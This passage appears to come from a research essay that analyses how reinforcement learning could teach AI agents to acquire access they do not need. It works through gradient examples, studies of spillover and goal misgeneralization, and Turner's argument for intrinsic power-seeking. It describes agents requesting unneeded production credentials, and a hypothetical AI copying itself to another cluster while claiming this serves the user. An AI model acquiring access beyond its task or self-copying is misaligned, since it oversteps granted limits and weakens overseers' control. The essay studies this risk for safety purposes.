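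Ordinary training also differs from training on coin-flip rewards because its reward gives real credit to some habits. When Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on correct answers, code use rose sharply at first, then gradually fell as the model got better at reasoning in prose. Causal credit can reverse an early increase in a habit once a better alternative appears. A neutral request gets no causal credit, so the reward would not correct a bias in its favour.

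## Acquisition chosen together with useful behaviour

In most of the calculations so far, the credential request had its own logit, so training could change how often the agent made the request without changing anything else. A real agent may request credentials as part of a way of working that training may favour for other reasons. A useless request can then become more common even under exact gradients, with no sampling noise and no bias in the algorithm.

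### Thorough work and quick work

Suppose the coding agent starts each bug by choosing, with equal probability, to work thoroughly or quickly. When it works thoroughly, it reads the surrounding code and tests its changes. Thorough work fixes 80% of bugs and quick work fixes 50%. The agent requests extra credentials in 90% of thorough attempts and 10% of quick ones, but the credentials never affect the result. The table shows 1,000 episodes.

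| Way of working | Credentials | Episodes | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | Requested | 450 | 360 |
| Thorough | Not requested | 50 | 40 |
| Quick | Requested | 50 | 25 |
| Quick | Not requested | 450 | 225 |

Within each way of working, the agent succeeds equally often with and without a request, so the average push on the request is zero. But the choice of thorough work gets an average push of 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.075 per episode. If q is the probability of thorough work, the agent requests credentials in a fraction 0.1 + 0.8q of episodes. At a step size of 0.1, average updates raise q from 50% to 75% in about 160 episodes and to 96% in 1,000, so the request rate climbs from 50% to 70% and then to 87%. It can't pass 90%, which is the request rate during thorough work, because training doesn't change that rate.

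Better credit assignment would not prevent this. The request already gets no credit, which is what a perfect method would give it. Training increases thorough work for a good reason, and requests increase too because the agent makes most of them during thorough work. If the agent had made most of its requests during quick work instead, the same training would have made them rarer.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe such changes with an equation that George Price introduced in evolutionary biology. Let s be 1 if an attempt contains a request and 0 if not, and let ω be the factor by which an update multiplies the probability of that attempt. Then

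change in request rate = Cov(ω, s)

If an update raises the share of thorough attempts from 50% to 60%, ω is 1.2 for thorough attempts and 0.8 for quick ones. The covariance is 0.08, so the request rate rises from 50% to 58%. The equation holds whatever caused the update, so a good fit doesn't show why a habit spread.

Soubki and colleagues used GRPO to train a small policy on 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each, to show that a trait can spread without affecting the reward. Every action had a hidden quality, which set its chance of earning a reward, and some actions also had a trait that the reward ignored. The policy could not choose a good action without its trait. The trait became more common when it tended to accompany high quality and rarer when it tended to accompany low quality.

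Their tests on language models are harder to interpret. They trained a small Qwen model on four-option arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. But following a suggestion that is right half the time beats guessing among four options, so it probably helped during training. They also tracked 15 internal features of another Qwen model as it trained on school maths problems. Features that initially correlated with correct answers generally became more active, while uncorrelated ones stayed near their starting levels. But some of the correlated features may have helped produce the correct answers.

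The thorough-and-quick example assumes that training mainly chooses between existing ways of working. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, observed this in a small language model that solved puzzles in an unfamiliar arithmetic. They first taught it to reason either forward from the input or backward from the result, and it picked between the two at random. Outcome-based training then taught it to match the method to the problem, which accounted for most of its gain in accuracy. When 90% of the training problems suited forward reasoning, the model used forward reasoning in about 90% of its answers. The researchers suggest that other models may learn to backtrack more during training because training selects strategies that visibly include backtracking.

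Real agents' strategies include many steps that could spread this way. *CARE-PO* (2026) examined 221 attempts by two Qwen models at GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, and judged 68% of their tool calls unnecessary to the evidence behind the answer. Like the idle spare credential, a call that one attempt didn't need may still help on average.

### When the agent acquires first

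In the reverse order, the agent first decides whether to request credentials, which it does half the time, and then settles on a way of working. It works thoroughly 90% of the time after a request and 10% of the time without one. The credit changes, although the numbers in the table stay the same. The agent now succeeds in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 77% of episodes with a request and 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 53% of those without. Q₁ − Q₀ is therefore 0.24, and the request gets an average push of 0.06 per episode.

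By the definition used so far, this request isn't neutral, so the first premise fails too. Yet the credentials themselves do nothing, and an agent that worked as thoroughly without them would succeed just as often. Q₁ and Q₀ include whatever the current agent tends to do next, so the request can look useful, just as a useless pill would look effective in a drug trial if taking it led patients to exercise. *Bad Habits* (2023) describes a related problem, policy confounding, in which an agent's own behaviour creates a misleading correlation. *Breaking Habits* (2025) explains that the resulting habits work only along the paths the agent usually follows.

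The credit would disappear if the agent learned to work thoroughly without making a request first. The agent does learn this during training, but it gets less practice as requests become more common. At a step size of 0.1, average updates raise the request rate from 50% to about 95% in 1,000 episodes, above the 90% limit that applied in the original order. By then the agent works thoroughly in only about 16% of the episodes without a request, up from 10%, and the request still appears to raise the success rate by 24 percentage points.

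In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) produced the same effect in a language model. They first trained Gemma 3 1B on example answers from two characters. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. Each answer begins with the character's name, and after this stage the model used each name about half the time. They then trained it only on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers but not the choice of name. The model came to introduce itself as Alice almost every time.

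The name doesn't help answer a multiple-choice question, but it earned credit because the model answered after "Alice" and refused after "Bob". Barzdukas and colleagues created that link on purpose, so their experiment shows that a useless first step can earn credit this way, but not how often ordinary training produces such links.

### Whole strategies in competition

Suppose instead that the agent picks its whole course of action at once, using a single softmax over three strategies. It requests credentials and succeeds 30% of the time, succeeds without requesting them 10% of the time, and fails without requesting them 60% of the time. As in Geodesic's example, the exact gradient moves each logit in proportion to the strategy's probability times its advantage. The policy succeeds 40% of the time, so the advantage is 0.6 for each successful strategy and −0.4 for the failing one.

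| Strategy | Starting probability | First change in logit | When 10% of attempts fail | When 1% fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request credentials and succeed | 30% | +0.18 | 80% | 95% |
| Succeed without credentials | 10% | +0.06 | 10% | 4% |
| Fail | 60% | −0.24 | 10% | 1% |

The strategy with the request is three times as common as the plain one, so its logit rises three times as fast. The plain strategy gains a little at first and then declines, although it never fails. The last two columns follow from two quantities that stay constant under the exact gradient. One is the sum of the logits, because their changes always add up to zero. The other, which Barzdukas and colleagues derive, is the difference in e^(−logit) between two strategies with equal rewards.

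Requests increased partly because failures, none of which included a request, disappeared. If the two successful strategies had kept their ratio of three to one, the request rate would have risen from 30% to only 75%. The rest of the increase comes from competition between these equally rewarded strategies.

To isolate the competition, suppose the agent requests credentials in 75% of both its failures and its successes. The four strategies then have probabilities of 30%, 10%, 45% and 15%, and requests are uncorrelated with success. With all four in one softmax, exact gradients still raise the request rate from 75% to about 89% by the time the agent succeeds in 90% of attempts. If the request had its own logit and success didn't depend on it, the rate would stay at 75%. The starting probabilities and rewards are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the policy represents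 its choices.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a general rule for GRPO by treating each approach to a problem as one option in a softmax. If yᵢ is the share of correct answers that use approach i, it changes at a rate proportional to

yᵢ(yᵢ − Σⱼ yⱼ²)

An approach's share therefore grows when it exceeds the sum of the squared shares. In the credential example the shares are 0.75 and 0.25 and the sum is 0.625, so the share of the strategy with the request grows and the share of the plain one falls. With enough training, the approach that was most common at the start replaces the others completely. The shares of incorrect approaches even out instead, because the largest falls fastest. This is why the request rate in the four-strategy example barely changes until successes outnumber failures.

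The experiments in *Rate or Fate?* don't test this rule directly, because they measured accuracy rather than which correct approach took over. Rad and colleagues trained a model on Python problems with deliberately faulty grading and found that accuracy improved clearly only when the grader passed correct answers more often than incorrect ones.

Finite samples make it harder for the rarer strategy to recover. Lochab and colleagues point out that a strategy gets almost no direct credit once it is too rare to appear in most groups of attempts. If the plain fix falls to 1% of attempts, about 92% of groups of eight won't include it.

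Some update rules don't favour the more common strategy in this way. The natural gradient raises the logits of both successful strategies by the same amount, so their ratio stays at three to one and the request rate levels off at 75%. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) shows that this update matches the replicator equation, an evolutionary model in which equally fit types keep the same relative proportions. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy also preserves the ratio in the end, because the best policy under that penalty multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded strategies by the same factor. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) finds that a correct answer's gain is proportional to its starting probability, which would widen the gap between 30% and 10% but leave their ratio unchanged.

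### When token-by-token choices avoid the competition

A language model writes one token at a time rather than choosing a whole strategy at once, and each choice depends on the text so far. If the model is equally likely to succeed whether or not it makes the request at a given point, the expected policy gradient from that choice is zero, however common the request is.

The success rates with and without a request also have to stay equal throughout training. Suppose the agent requests credentials in 75% of episodes and initially succeeds 40% of the time whether or not it requests them. Suppose also that the rest of the task is a single choice that decides the result, and that the agent learns this choice separately for episodes with and without a request. It then gets three times as much practice after a request, so it soon succeeds more often in those episodes, and the request starts to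 receive credit for the difference. At a step size of 0.1, the request rate rises to about 90% in 400 episodes.

A network uses the same weights on both paths, so much of what it learns about fixing bugs after a request should also help it fix them without one. If that learning carries over completely, the success rates stay equal and the request rate stays at 75%.

The competition may return if the agent plans ahead. Suppose it first writes "get production access, then fix the bug", "fix the bug" or a plan that won't work, and then does what it wrote. The plans compete when the agent chooses between them, and training makes the more common of the two working plans more likely relative to the other. If the agent chose the plan that includes access, it has already committed to requesting it before it reaches that step.

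### What it takes to separate them

A defender of the cancellation argument can reply that a small penalty on requests should eventually remove these associations, provided the agent sometimes does the useful work without a request, because in all of these examples it could succeed just as often without one. With exact gradients, the associations do eventually disappear, but the penalty and training time needed vary enormously.

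The reply works best when the agent decides to work thoroughly before it decides whether to make the request. Any penalty for the request then directly discourages the request without discouraging thorough work much. Once the agent nearly always works thoroughly, a penalty of 0.01 per request lowers the request rate from 90% to 50% in about 13,000 episodes at a step size of 0.1. A penalty of 0.1 produces the same drop in about 1,300 episodes.

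When the request comes first, a penalty smaller than its apparent benefit of 0.24 initially only slows the rise in requests. A small penalty is effective only after the agent has learned to work thoroughly without a request. A developer could speed up this learning by preventing requests in a random half of the training episodes and leaving those forced choices out of the update. After about 1,800 episodes, the agent would work thoroughly at least 90% of the time without credentials. The apparent benefit of the request would then be about 0.02, so a penalty of 0.03 would outweigh it.

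When one softmax chooses among three whole strategies, the penalty must exceed 0.5 to stop the strategy with the request from gaining on the plain one at the start. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients, the probability of every strategy that earns less than the best one tends to zero, so any penalty is enough in the long run. But at a step size of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.01, the strategy with the request first rises above 98% probability, and the plain one takes about 95,000 episodes to catch up. With a penalty of 0.1, it catches up after about 1,300 episodes.

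Experiments confirm that direct penalties can remove needless steps. In *Spurious Tool Use*, models had learned to search the web more often when a misleading cue appeared, even on maths problems. With a penalty of 0.5 for each call that a judge considered unnecessary, searches on one set of school maths problems fell from 40% to 0.2%, and accuracy rose from 83% to 93%. However, that penalty is half the reward for a correct answer, and a judge can easily see that a school maths problem doesn't need a web search but would find it harder to decide whether a repair needs database access.

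Smaller changes to the training reward can also have a large effect. In *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026), agents that answered questions about images made an average of 3.11 tool calls when training rewarded only the answer and its format. Adding rewards that depended on new information and duplicated goals cut this to 1.55 calls, with accuracy unchanged at about 70%. About half of the original calls were therefore not needed for that accuracy. But when the added reward depended only on whether a call's goal suited the task, the agents made 5.36 calls, and their accuracy on search questions collapsed.

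Soubki and colleagues propose penalising any unwanted trait that training amplifies, but the developer must know which trait to measure. Lochab and colleagues propose giving more credit to rare correct answers and less to common ones, to make all correct answers equally likely. Their method doesn't single out any trait. If "fix the bug" and "request credentials, then fix the bug" counted as two different correct answers, the rate of credential requests would move towards 50%. An agent that started at 75% would request credentials less often, but one that started at 10% would request them more often.

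## Weights shared between situations where acquisition helps and where it does not

Credential requests can become more common along with thorough work on a single kind of task. They can also spread from tasks where they help to tasks where they don't, because a network uses the same weights whether the bug is in a web page or a payment system. An update that makes requests more likely on one bug will usually change the request rate on others. This violates the fourth premise, that training can change one habit without changing anything else.

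### One logit for every task

Suppose a single logit sets the request rate on every bug. In 20% of episodes the bug involves a remote server, and extra credentials raise the chance of success by 10 percentage points. In the other 80% they make no difference. The table also shows a case where a request lowers the chance of success by 3 percentage points on those other bugs, perhaps because the agent gets sidetracked in the database.

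| Kind of bug | Share of episodes | Effect of a request if it is free | Effect if it costs 3 points on other bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-server bugs | 20% | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Other bugs | 80% | 0 | −0.03 |
| Weighted average | | +0.02 | −0.004 |

When requests are free, the average push on the logit is

p(1 − p)(0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0) = 0.02 · p(1 − p)

This is the same push that the spare credential received, so the request rate again climbs from 5% to 50% in about 12,400 episodes at a step size of 0.1, but now it climbs on every bug. The whole increase comes from the remote-server bugs. On the other bugs the request is neutral, and the credit from those episodes cancels, as the argument implies. Someone who studied only those bugs would see a useless request become steadily more common and might wrongly blame drift or a biased algorithm.

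With the 3-point loss, the average is 0.02 − 0.024 = −0.004, and requests become rarer everywhere, including on the remote-server bugs, where they add 10 points. The decline is slow, taking about 62,000 episodes to go from 50% to 5%. Any loss above 2.5 points would make requests rarer. But if remote-server bugs made up 25% of episodes instead of 20%, the average would be +0.0025 and requests would again become more common, even with the 3-point loss.

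### When the network can tell the tasks apart

A single logit exaggerates the problem, since a language model can easily distinguish many kinds of bug. Suppose instead that the logit is the sum of two parameters, one shared by all bugs and one specific to the kind of bug. Credit from a remote-server bug raises the shared parameter and the remote-server parameter by equal amounts. For other bugs, only the shared parameter rises, so their logit rises half as fast. When the request rate on remote-server bugs has risen from 5% to 95%, the rate on other bugs has risen from 5% to 50%.

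Lowering the parameter specific to the other bugs would undo the useless half of this change without reducing reward. But if requests carry no penalty, the average gradient on that parameter is zero, so it stays where it is. An agent that requests credentials on every bug earns the same reward as one that requests them only on remote-server bugs. The ability to distinguish the two kinds of bug limits how much the habit spreads to the other bugs, but the reward does not reverse any spread that has already happened.

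Penalizing requests on the other bugs lowers the request rate there. With a penalty of 3 points per request, that rate falls from the start while the rate on remote-server bugs rises. With a single logit, the same penalty lowered both rates. With a penalty of 1 point, the rate on the other bugs first climbs from 5% to about 17% over roughly 10,000 episodes, then begins to fall.

These figures assume just two kinds of bug. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, studies a model with many problems, each with its own parameter, plus one parameter shared by all of them. Training on a problem updates only that problem's parameter and the shared one. The more problems there are, the more the shared parameter dominates.

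Suppose an agent trains on 100 equally common tasks and credentials help on 20 of them. Each useful task's own parameter supplies about 5% of the rise in that task's logit, and the shared parameter supplies the rest. When the agent requests credentials 95% of the time on the 20 useful tasks, it requests them about 93% of the time on the 80 others. If the useful tasks share a recognisable feature, such as a mention of a remote server, a parameter that responds to that feature will be updated on all 20, and the request rate on the other tasks will be closer to 50%. The spillover therefore depends on whether the network already represents the difference between the useful tasks and the others, and on how strongly that representation affects the decision to request credentials.

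### How far updates spread in trained models

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) measured this spillover in language models with about 3 billion parameters. In one of their tasks, a model reads a Python function and says whether it is correct or buggy. If it says "buggy", it must also supply an input, and it gets a reward only if the function fails on that input. If it says "correct", it gets a smaller reward whether or not the function is correct. When the function is buggy, the model must choose between looking for the bug and taking the smaller, certain reward.

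In one run, a model was trained only on buggy programs, with a reward that made looking for the bug worthwhile on average. After 10 steps it called 92% of unseen buggy programs buggy. After 30 steps it also called every correct program buggy, although it had judged 80% of them correct before training. This was a single run, but the drop from 80% to 0% is hard to attribute to chance. The training set contained no correct programs, so no reward had encouraged or discouraged calling them buggy. Tasks where acquiring credentials has no penalty and no benefit contribute as little to the average update as those missing programs did, even if such tasks make up most of the training set.

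Adding correct programs to the training set discouraged the models from calling them buggy, because that answer earned no reward, but this worked only when the reward for looking for the bug was low enough. When looking for the bug earned about twice as much reward on average as the safe answer, two models still called nearly 80% of correct programs correct after 100 steps. When it earned three times as much, that share fell to 13% and 30% within 40 steps and had recovered to only about half by step 100. Bottman and Oblomkov had used the models' gradients before training to predict a limit of about 2.2 times. Strong credit in one kind of situation can therefore outweigh a penalty in another, at least for a while.

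They also used logic puzzles in which the models had to decide whether a statement followed from given facts and rules. Before reinforcement learning, the models in effect had one setting for all puzzles. An update from one kind of puzzle moved the verdict on the other kind about as much as an update from that other kind did, with a ratio of 1.03. The ratio is 0.5 in the two-parameter example and 1 with a single logit.

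The spillover did not last where the reward discouraged it. In the runs that gave the honest answer a slightly higher reward, the puzzles where "yes" was right did at first make the model more likely to say "yes" to the others. Honest answers fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then recovered to between 94% and 98%.

In other runs, the reward favoured the dishonest answer, and the model ended up answering that nearly everything followed from the rules. Bottman and Oblomkov tested ten of these models with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity. Given one random puzzle of each kind, the probe ranked the two correctly 92% to 99% of the time. So the models still represented the difference between the puzzles but no longer acted on it. An agent could likewise recognise that a bug is unrelated to the production database and still request access to it.

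These tasks all involve choosing between two fixed verdicts, which the models had practised in a fixed format. Requests for access in varied work may be less tightly linked. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) finds that whether training raises or lowers a token's probability can depend on other tokens in the same batch as well as on its own advantage. The influence is strongest between two occurrences of the same token when the model is unsure of both and represents their contexts similarly. Requests for credentials use similar words in many tasks, so some spillover between them is likely. It should be largest between tasks that the model represents similarly and for an agent that is still unsure whether to ask.

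### Removing the shared weights

If shared weights cause the spillover, it should disappear when each situation has its own weights. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested this in *Wrong the Same Way* with a tiny network that learned 64 single-digit multiplications. The automatic grader accepted the right answer to each problem and one particular wrong answer. In some runs the accepted wrong answer was different for each problem, and in others it was the same for many problems.

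Before training, about 13% of the network's accepted answers were wrong. Training reduced this share to 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer, but it ended at 16% when all 64 problems had the same one. With GRPO, the share fell by about 10 percentage points in the first case and rose by 66 in the second. GRPO increased the share when more than about 27% of problems accepted the same wrong answer. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems that accepted the same wrong answer made almost no difference.

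This resembles the single-logit example, in which a habit becomes more or less common according to its average effect over all tasks. In a second version of the experiment, shared weights suppressed useful behaviour. The network started out giving one particular wrong answer about equally often on all the problems. Even when that answer was accepted on half of the problems, its share of the accepted answers was 6 or 7 points lower with shared weights than with separate weights, because it was penalised on the other half. In the same way, an agent may stop making helpful requests because requests reduce its reward in other situations.

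The direction of the change sometimes depended on the learning rate, and individual runs varied a lot. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the final share of wrong answers ranged from 2% to 56% across ten runs. Training on the problems that rejected the wrong answer also discouraged it much more strongly than training would discourage useless credential requests that don't reduce the reward, because a rejected answer loses the whole reward and a useless request may lose none.

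Ding removed the sharing in a different way, in a small network that compared the sums of two groups of three digits. Training sampled three answers to each problem and rewarded the majority answer, without using the correct one. Earlier researchers had found that language models trained this way remained stable with up to 128 problems but failed with 512 or more. Ding's network could fail in the same way, giving the same answer to every problem while its reward approached the maximum, and failed more often as the number of problems grew.

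Ding then rebuilt the network so that no weight change could push all the answers in the same direction, and it never collapsed. The collapse returned when Ding added back a single shared parameter. Nearly every run failed when that parameter's influence was about as large as the effect that training on a problem has on its own answer. This is good evidence that the shared direction caused the failure.

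A majority vote also rewards a wrong answer that the network gives consistently, so training reinforces the failure. A test suite would penalise an agent that gave the same patch for every bug. Useless credential requests fall between these cases if nothing penalises them, because they don't receive any credit of their own either. They should spread only as long as requests in other situations keep receiving credit.

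Ding also added a reward term that kept the two answers equally common overall. The network stopped giving the same answer every time, but its answers followed another pattern unrelated to the task, and accuracy still fell to chance. Similarly, holding an agent's overall request rate at 20% would not guarantee that the requests came on the 20% of tasks where they help.

### Keys and chests

The best-known example of an agent collecting too much comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained an agent to open chests in a maze game. Opening a chest used up one key, and only opening chests earned a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The researchers then put the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

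The agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues describe it as having learned to collect as many keys as possible and sometimes visit chests. This behaviour doesn't show whether the agent wants keys for their own sake, because a fixed habit of walking towards keys would look much the same.

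The training mazes never had spare keys, so this experiment shows how an update made under shortage affects an agent's behaviour in a surplus when no training there has corrected it. It doesn't show how an agent behaves after practising with both shortage and surplus. Bottman and Oblomkov's model had a similar gap in its training when it called every correct program buggy.

Language models can also go after keys they don't need. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid, drawn in text, to reach a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 attempts. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its moves that weren't on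 a shortest route took it closer to the key.

In another grid, two equally short routes led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67% of attempts, compared with about half for an agent with no preference between the routes. It reached the goal in 71% of attempts with the key present and 76% with it absent, a difference that could be due to chance.

Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. They didn't train the model or compare it before and after reinforcement learning. The association could come from human text about games, and the prompt, which explained what keys and doors do, may also have drawn attention to the key. The study shows that a model can carry a habit of acquisition into a situation where it's useless, but not that outcome-based training produced the habit.

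In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) controlled the training of 108 agents, which learned to reach objects of a given colour and shape in mazes. Of these, 12 had one goal, and 96 were then trained on a second. Brown and Young then offered each agent pairs of objects, many of which it had never seen, and recorded which it reached first. The agents' choices were consistent enough that a single score for each object correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would prefer in about 90% of new pairs.

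Agents that had learned to pursue a shape or colour in the first stage still favoured it after the second, even if the second goal didn't have it. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more and learned less about whatever was new in the second goal.

Brown and Young explain this with a simple model. Each object's value is a weighted sum of its features, and training on a goal changes the weights only in the direction of that goal's features, until the agent values the goal enough. In the simplest version, the agent starts with no preferences and all features count equally. Training it to reach a red cross then gives a blue cross half as much value as the red one, because they share one of two features. This matches the spillover in the two-parameter example. In the real agents, value usually spread more strongly through shared shape than through shared colour.

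The model also explains why old values persist. The second stage changes the values of its own goal's features, and if the old goal's features don't come up, no reward lowers their values. An agent that learned to request credentials in an early stage, where they helped, could therefore keep requesting them after a later stage in which requesting them neither helped nor was penalized.

Brown and Young used one kind of network and trained each agent only once. A version of their model that ignored the order of the two stages predicted the agents' choices almost as well, so the order mattered less than the fact that both stages had a lasting effect. None of the objects was a resource, so an agent never had to decide whether one would be useful later.

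### Larger models and more varied training

The problem may shrink as agents improve, because a larger model can represent finer differences between tasks and more varied training gives it more chances to learn which differences matter. Several experiments support this.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps to reach a coin. When the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, the agents learned to run to the end and usually ignored a coin placed elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a replication, reported that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere.

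Other cases needed much more variety. In Langosco and colleagues' maze with a piece of cheese, the agent kept relying on the cheese's usual location until the region where it could appear was quite large. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built a new version of the keys-and-chests game and trained agents mostly on levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, with the rest having 10 keys and 3 chests. The agents kept collecting too many keys until about 10% of the levels had more keys than chests. In a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish, separating the two in 1% of levels was enough to teach the agent to go for the cheese.

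In all these games the wrong habit reduces reward. Running past the coin loses the reward, and collecting spare keys delays opening the chests, whose reward shrinks with time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level "distinguishing" if an agent that perfectly pursues the wrong goal can fall short of the best possible reward. On any other level, training never discourages the wrong goal, since pursuing it perfectly also earns the most reward.

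Suppose the wrong goal is to get credentials and then fix the bug. If requesting credentials carries no penalty, an agent that pursues this goal perfectly loses no reward on bugs where they are useless, so those bugs do not distinguish the wrong goal from the right one. Adding more of them to the training set would dilute the credit from the bugs where credentials help, which slows the spread of the habit but does not reverse it. Variety helps only if some of the added tasks penalize needless requests.

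Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested methods that select the levels with the highest regret, which is how far the agent falls short of the best possible reward. In the maze where the cheese was usually in a corner, these methods worked when only 1% of the original levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training needed about 10%. In the keys-and-chests game, one of them did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best possible reward from the agent's own past results, and the agent rarely did well on surplus levels by chance. But even a perfect estimate wouldn't help with free credentials, because requesting them causes no regret.

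The evidence on model size is mixed. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* reports that needless tool calls under outcome-only rewards grew more in smaller models, which supports the optimistic view. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), however, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks, while a Qwen model with 1.7 billion made 864. The two models come from different companies and were trained differently, so size may not explain the gap, but the larger model still overused tools.

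In the same paper, prompts that discouraged tool use reduced calls on all tasks, including hard ones where the tools were necessary. For one Qwen model, each avoided call reduced accuracy about 2.5 times as much on hard tasks as on easy ones. One would expect this if the prompt lowered a single tendency to call tools that all tasks share. Asking the models to reason before deciding helped on easy tasks but still suppressed useful calls on hard ones.

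Agents can make finer choices when they have the relevant information. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, privilege labels reduced premature switching but irrelevant labels in the same format did not, so the labels helped because of the information in them. Outcome-based training may not teach agents to look for this information, since an agent that ignores it may still pass every test.

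A small penalty for each request would make needless requests lower the reward, but its effect on the agent depends on how well the network separates the tasks. Suppose the penalty is 0.03, whether or not the credentials help. A request still adds 0.07 to the reward on remote-server bugs, but it now subtracts 0.03 on the others. With a single logit, the average effect is 0.02 − 0.03 = −0.01, so the agent gradually stops making requests even where they help. With the two-parameter network, requests on remote-server bugs become more common, slowly at first, while requests on the others decline. A developer can tell which is happening by tracking the request rate separately for tasks that need the access and tasks that don't.

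## Whether surviving credit makes acquisition an end in itself

A developer who tracks the request rate can find out that an agent asks for credentials where they are useless, but not why. The agent may be acting out of habit, it may wrongly expect the credentials to help, or it may have come to want access. These causes produce similar behavior on familiar bugs, but different behavior when the agent meets an opportunity that training never offered, such as an administrator's password left in a shared folder.

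Acquisition is a habit if familiar circumstances trigger it, whatever it leads to. It is a means if the agent expects it to serve some other aim. It is an end if the agent chooses actions because they bring more access, even when that access serves no other aim. Intrinsic power-seeking is the acquisition of power as an end.

### Telling a habit from a means or an end

Some changes to the coding task would make the three kinds of agent behave differently.

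| Change to the task | Habit | Means | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can see that the credentials are useless | Still requests them | Stops | Still requests them |
| The usual request form is gone, but an unfamiliar route leads to the same credentials | Doesn't look for the route | Takes it if the credentials would help | Takes it even if they wouldn't |
| A request lowers the chance of fixing the bug | Requests at any price | Stops once the loss outweighs the benefit | Pays up to some price |

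No single row is enough to show that an agent treats acquisition as an end in itself. GPT-OSS-20B picked up a key in a grid with no door, but it could have done so out of habit or because it treated acquisition as an end. An agent that worked out a new way to get credentials it knew were useless would be much better evidence that it treated acquisition as an end.

The credentials also have to be useless as far as the agent can tell. Otherwise, it may take them to save for a later task, or because it doubts what the prompt says about them. Credentials that expire when the job finishes rule out saving them, if the agent believes they expire. An agent with a hidden long-term aim would also gather access that its current task doesn't need. It would still be acquiring that access as a means, though the user would have at least as much reason to worry.

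### Turner's argument and the insurance objection

Turner's argument for intrinsic power-seeking has six steps:

1. People will set up AI systems to complete tasks autonomously and reliably.
2. This process will reinforce and generalise behaviour that completes tasks reliably.
3. Many tasks involve seeking power.
4. The AI will complete those tasks by seeking power.
5. Training will repeatedly reinforce the AI's past power-seeking actions.
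6. The reinforced circuits will probably prioritise gaining power for the AI's own sake, and not just for the user's benefit.

He concludes that the AI will probably seek power for itself when it can. In another version he weakens "likely" to "a decent chance".

Steps 2, 5 and 6 depend on how training assigns credit. The cancellation argument counts against step 5, but only for power that doesn't raise the odds of success. If a task requires power, as steps 3 and 4 suppose, even perfect credit assignment would reinforce seeking it. Proving that all incidental credit cancels would therefore not refute Turner. His argument depends mostly on step 6, the inference from what the agent did in training to what it will want afterwards.

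In Turner's mild example, an AI reserves a bit more compute than it needs, "just in case". He calls this closer to a statistical bias, since each decision could pass for an honest mistake. In his dangerous example, the AI copies itself to another cluster and explains that this will give the user better service. He compares both to sycophancy in chatbots. Human raters approve of answers that agree with them, so training may strengthen a general tendency to echo the user.

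The essayist gwern objected that this is ordinary instrumental behaviour. An agent that works for many kinds of people will run into trouble it can't foresee, so it should keep some savings and buy a little spare compute. People buy insurance and add checks to new code for the same reason, though they usually end up needing neither. gwern also doubted that "intrinsic" marks a real difference, because every agent at some level stops deliberating and just acts. For example, a muscle contracts when a nerve fires, and the movement still serves the person's purpose.

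According to another commenter's paraphrase of Turner's answer, the reinforced circuits are parts of an agent that, as a whole, seeks power "just 'cuz". The circuits are not little agents with their own desires, and they are not carrying out a larger plan that calls for power.

gwern has a point about the evidence. Turner predicts that AI agents will be easy to steer towards power, and that they will seek it in unfamiliar settings without any larger plan. Habit and misjudged caution would both produce that too. The spare credential is insurance in exactly gwern's sense, since it sits idle in 97% of successes and is still worth having. But a sensible buyer stops buying insurance at some price. Someone who moves to a hilltop and keeps paying for flood cover isn't insuring against anything. Turner's claim is about agents like that, and it comes apart from gwern's only when the cover is plainly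 worthless and the agent can see that it is.

### Which computations reward strengthens

Turner gave the reasoning behind step 6 in an earlier essay, *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argues that reward strengthens the computations that lead to rewarded actions, rather than giving the agent a goal. If a trainer rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its ability to spot rubbish and its tendency to pick it up. The robot need not end up wanting reward, because thoughts about reward may have played no part in its actions.

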